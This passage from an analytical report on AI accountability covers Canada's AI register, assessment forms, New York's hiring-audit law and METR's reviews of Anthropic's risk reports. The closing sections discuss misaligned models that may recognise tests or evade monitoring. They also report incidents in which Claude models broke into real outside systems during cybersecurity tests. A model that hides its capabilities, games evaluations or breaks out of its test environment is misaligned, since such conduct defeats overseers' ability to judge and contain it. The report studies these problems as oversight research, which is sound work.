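In November 2025 Canada also released a register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions. It counted the standard fields, then coded the descriptions for information on data, procedures, training, uncertainty and staff judgement. Of the systems, 86% were for internal use and about 21% used personal information, while 24% of the entries did not specify the data. The entries rarely explained how employees learned to interpret outputs or recognise errors. Some described systems that classify or summarise documents without mentioning that such systems make mistakes.

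Das and colleagues conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability", because people can see that a system exists but learn too little to challenge it. They acknowledge that this finding is about the register and not about how the systems perform. The coding also depends on interpretation. One researcher did the first round and the team settled disagreements by discussion, without calculating how often the coders agreed. The OECD describes the register as an early version, meant to gather feedback, that officials assembled from existing sources, including impact assessments, so some of the gaps may come from the way they compiled it.

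Calculating Canada's compliance rate would require a list of every system that the directive covers. Dividing the 22 assessments by the 409 systems gives a misleading figure of 5%, because the two counts are more than a year apart and many of the 409 are internal tools or projects in development that may not need an assessment.

### An experiment with three forms

The public records can't show how teams fill in the forms. Johnson and Heidari tried to find out in March 2023, after noticing that organisations had released many of the best-known forms without any public evaluation. They recruited 38 students with some knowledge of machine learning from a university course on AI and society, and gave them an 80-minute online class. Each team of three or four had a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and at least one user representative.

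Student teams assessed an imaginary video agent realistic enough to pass for a person. Half assessed it as a general-purpose product and half as a tool for first-round job interviews. The teams used a form from the US Chief Information Officers Council, the Canadian questionnaire or Microsoft's template. Every student answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The students also rated machine-learning experts as slightly more responsible for dealing with harms (4.50, up from 4.24). Some raised problems that nobody had listed at the start, such as job losses among people who would never use the product, and more of them suggested concrete measures.

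The form affected which harms students noticed. Five who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and no user of the other forms did. Several who used the American form worried about children, and it was the only form with a question about them. A well-chosen question can therefore direct a team's attention to a harm it would have missed. Leaving out a question probably makes a team more likely to miss a harm. One student pointed out that the Canadian form, in the version they used, had no question about which groups the model could harm disproportionately, and a busy team might not consider this unprompted.

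The students also found that a completed form can achieve little. One objected that the Canadian form gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what it should contain. Others could not work out how the form turned their answers into a score, and one wanted to see which other answers would have lowered it. Showing this would help an honest team learn which safeguards count, but it would also help a dishonest team choose answers that lower its score. Students who assessed the general-purpose product found that all three forms fitted it badly because they could not name a final use.

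The experiment had no control group, so the students' concern might have risen just as much from eighty minutes of discussion in assigned roles without a form, or from answering the same questionnaire twice. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call their figures suggestive. The product did not exist, so nobody could check whether the students' concerns were justified, and no one had a launch date or a budget to defend. The study shows that people name more possible harms after completing a form, but real teams also have to find the harms their system actually causes and persuade a manager to act. OpenLoop, an earlier project that Johnson and Heidari mention, was closer to working conditions because researchers designed a new form with ten European AI companies.

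A language model can now draft a fluent answer for every field in minutes, a complication the class did not face. This could help a small agency that doesn't know where to start, and the model might suggest a harm the team has overlooked. But if employees paste in the draft and sign it, they skip the discussion that may have changed the students' minds, and the completed form is weaker evidence that anyone thought about the system.

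### Comparisons that would settle the question

The evidence shows that a compulsory deadline gets many forms completed, though late and unevenly. It shows much less about whether organisations identify real harms, since it consists mainly of individual cases, such as DWP and Amsterdam, and a classroom exercise about an imaginary product. The evidence on whether assessments change or stop systems is weaker still. Amsterdam ended its pilot for a documented reason, but most of the American withdrawals have no public explanation. None of this shows that self-assessment is useless, because nobody has compared similar systems with and without it.

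Researchers could test whether forms help teams find harms by planting a known fault in a system and giving copies to many teams. The system might be a fraud model that flags honest people in group B at twice the rate of those in group A. One set of teams would complete a standard form, and the other would get the same time and data but no form. If 30% of teams without a form and 50% of teams with one would find the fault, the researchers would need about 93 teams in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third set of similar size could edit a form drafted by a language model. By comparison, the classroom study had only 38 students, in about a dozen teams divided among three forms.

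A government could test whether assessments change decisions by choosing at random which systems staff must assess this year and which next year. At the end of the first year, testers who did not know which systems had been assessed would measure each system's error rates for different groups of people and count how many systems their owners had repaired or withdrawn. The US government listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025, enough for such a trial, but it gave them all the same deadline.

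Improving the inventories would be much cheaper. Agencies could keep earlier versions online and record, for each system they reclassify, move back to a pilot or retire, what prompted the change and which test result they relied on. If ICE had done this for Hurricane Score, the public would know whether an assessment ended it.

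## Do outside audits find what insiders miss?

Unlike the inspectors general, outside auditors in New York City have to compare how AI systems treat different groups. The city's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and requires employers to have an outside auditor check certain hiring tools for bias every year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

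### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law applies when an employer or employment agency uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or evaluate employees for promotion. An independent auditor compares the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer posts a summary of the latest audit on its website and tells candidates it will use the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the notice must name the characteristics the tool assesses.

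Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the women (30%) and 100 of the men (50%). The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination case.

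The auditor also has a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave it to auditors how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An audit may even leave out some past periods, as long as it discloses this. Suppose the 400 people applied in two rounds:

| Round | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
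|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.3 |
| Second | 45 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.9 |
| Both | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.6 |

An audit of only the second round would give a figure of 0.9. That figure best describes how the tool works now if the vendor repaired it between the rounds, but if the vendor changed nothing, leaving out the first round hides most of the gap. A reader told only that the audit omits the first round can't tell which is true.

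For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The hiring tool from the earlier example had a ratio of 0.90 at a cut-off near the median. An employer using it to shortlist only applicants who score above 80, where the ratio was 0.60, could therefore still publish a figure of about 0.9.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the impact ratio itself, the reliability of the data and the choice of groups among the points that need attention. They work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits. The law doesn't cover age or disability, so a tool that rejects most applicants over 50 could pass every required comparison. Wright and colleagues found that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data and the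 inner workings of its tool, so the auditor may also be unable to explain a gap.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The students' search doesn't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent their notices by email or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. Some may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. They could therefore count the employers that had visibly complied, but not those that had failed to.

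These figures are dated, but later numbers were also low. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. This may mean the tools treated groups roughly equally, but employers also had a reason to publish only good results. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer with one violation would pay at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. If ten employers commission audits and the four with ratios below 0.8 keep theirs private, all six published audits will show ratios of at least 0.8.

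### How employers can stay outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose two employers buy the same hiring software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and references 30%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30%, the interview 35% and references 35%, so it doesn't. This modest change in the weights removes the duty to audit, though the software could be just as biased at both companies. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can properly treat themselves as not covered by the law if human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

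Employers make this judgement themselves, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. The duty also falls on employers alone, although most lease their tools from vendors that know far more about how the tools work. New York State legislators have proposed bills that, as originally written, would close the gap for human-led decisions and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

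The same discretion limits what the audits can show about hiring in general. Employers with biased tools may have mostly kept human managers in the predominant role, at least on paper. If so, even 200 audits, instead of the 18 the students found, would have overrepresented employers with less biased tools.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's chief auditor, published an audit of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. His office called the enforcement "ineffective".

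According to DLA Piper, the department reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

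This is the best direct comparison of a first and second review in New York, because both teams examined the same documents. It favours the outside auditors, but the 17 problems were only potential ones, and one company may account for several of them, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The Comptroller's staff were independent of the department, but they may also have been more thorough or had more time. A department employee who had followed the workbook might have found many of the same problems.

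Both teams also started from companies that had published something. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will miss the employers that disclose the least.

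The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could show how much weight recruiters give to a score, which a posted summary can't. An August 2026 overview from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described the law as in effect and cited the audit's findings of significant enforcement gaps. The promised measures could uncover more violations, but none of them sets a pass mark or changes which tools the law covers.

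### Audits of governments' own systems

DiNapoli's office also examines how New York City itself uses AI. Its 2023 audit covered the police, the education department, the buildings department and the children's services agency, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance. The auditors followed up three years later, and Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reports that, as of April 2026, the city had only partly implemented the recommendations.

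The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools. It still lacked a complete inventory of those tools, consistent citywide standards and a formal process for the public to raise concerns. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and agencies reported their own tools. The city replied that its annual list of algorithmic tools, published in March, was the longest so far. That is progress, but readers can't tell from the list how many tools the agencies left out.

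The city council had meanwhile ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of city agencies' tools and create a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer the administration had budgeted six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending, checked nine algorithms against basic requirements for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Only three met them all. The other six had weaknesses that included poor control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias and the risk of unauthorised access. Two years later, the court surveyed 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. The survey covered far more systems than the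 audit but relied on the organisations' own reports, so it can't show whether the 2022 findings hold for the rest.

Public auditors have an advantage over most private ones because the organisation they examine can't drop them after a bad report. This was useful in New York, where information about the city's partial progress would have come mostly from the city itself without the follow-up. But the Comptroller recommends changes and does not order them, and after three years the city had still not carried out much of the advice.

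### METR's review of Anthropic

Illinois's mandatory audits of frontier developers don't begin until 2028, so the evidence on frontier models comes from reviews developers have agreed to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models, has done several for Anthropic. Anthropic assesses how much danger its own models pose in its risk reports.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment unknown to the company was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in its case, including that models might recognise tests more often than its staff believed.

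In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed for METR that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

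Anthropic and METR thus reached the same verdict on the July models for different reasons. Safety that comes from training may carry over to a more capable successor with similar training, but safety that comes from being unable to do much damage becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal version of the risk report. It contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR told the public that the confidential evidence was less reassuring, but it did not discover a hidden fault, because Anthropic's staff already knew about the examples they had put in the internal report.

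Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR reworded some passages and clarified some points without changing its conclusions. It called the exercise "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, the reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had been able to read unredacted drafts, get written answers and interview staff.

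### More access, more redactions

METR's other reviews show that outside criticism can change what a company writes. A better argument helps readers, though revising a report is much easier than revising a model. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR disagreed mainly about how readily Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect a problem. In May 2026, METR found that the section on automated research in another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases, METR published a second review that took account of planned revisions, which it expected to appear in the public text.

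On 5 November 2026, METR published two reviews for which it had much more access, including to a private version of the August risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

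*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private texts. In public, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement is consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2.

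However, outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR published its October review on misalignment without redactions, but it had seen far less information for that review.

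Preparing for an outside review can also reveal faults before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the first scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

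Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. METR didn't find the fourth incident, but Anthropic's staff might have missed it if no outside review had been coming.

### The cases compared

| Who examined | What they could see | Criteria | Who paid | Power to compel changes |
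|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias auditors under Local Law 144 | Results by group, but usually not the vendor's model or training data | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The employer | None |
| New York State Comptroller | The city's AI governance, its enforcement work and the audits that companies had posted | Local Law 144 and the Comptroller's earlier recommendations | The public | Recommendations only |
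| Netherlands Court of Audit | Nine government algorithms, then survey answers on 433 systems | A set of basic requirements | The public | Recommendations only |
| METR, misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion | METR's separate September evaluation was unpaid | None, and Anthropic could veto publication |

In the unpaid evaluation in the bottom row, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Working without a fee removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that hopes for access to the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

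Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Anthropic also expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The November reviews suggest that this kind of access better informs METR's judgement. But it doesn't give METR a right to see what the company would rather withhold, and no law does yet.

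In these cases, outsiders added most clearly to insiders' reports when they could examine the same evidence and publish a different judgement. The Comptroller identified 17 potential problems where the city had identified one, and METR agreed with the insiders' conclusion but rejected much of their reasoning. The reporters in Amsterdam, who also had good access, found a disparity that the city had not looked for. Outsiders did worst where insiders controlled whether there was anything to examine, as with bias auditors, who cannot assess an employer that never hired one.

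### How to isolate the effect of independence

The cases can't show how much of this was due to independence, because the outsiders also differed from the insiders in access, skills, time and criteria. An experiment could isolate the effect of independence by using a planted fault, like the proposed test of assessment forms. Here the teams would be auditors with similar experience, and each would get the same hiring tool, fee, deadline and criteria.

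A random draw would decide two things for each team: whether it has full or limited access, and who appoints it. A company would choose half of the teams and decide whether to hire them again. A regulator would assign and pay the other half. These invented results show why both factors have to vary:

| Who appoints the team | Teams that report the fault with limited access | Teams that report it with full access |
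|---|---|---|
| The company | 30% | 60% |
| A regulator | 40% | 70% |

Independence adds 10 percentage points at either level of access, and full access adds 30. But in practice, the auditor with full access is often close to the company, and the independent one has less access. Someone who compared only those two would see 60% for the auditor close to the company and 40% for the independent one, and wrongly conclude that independence makes audits worse.

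The researchers should also collect each team's working notes, because the final reports alone don't show whether a team missed the fault or recorded it in its notes and left it out of the report. A team that missed it needs better skills or more access, while one that left it out needs a different client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with environmental regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

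The reform changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The researchers could recognise false reports by having a second team measure the same chimney. With AI systems, researchers could instead plant a fault, so that they would know what an honest and competent auditor ought to find.
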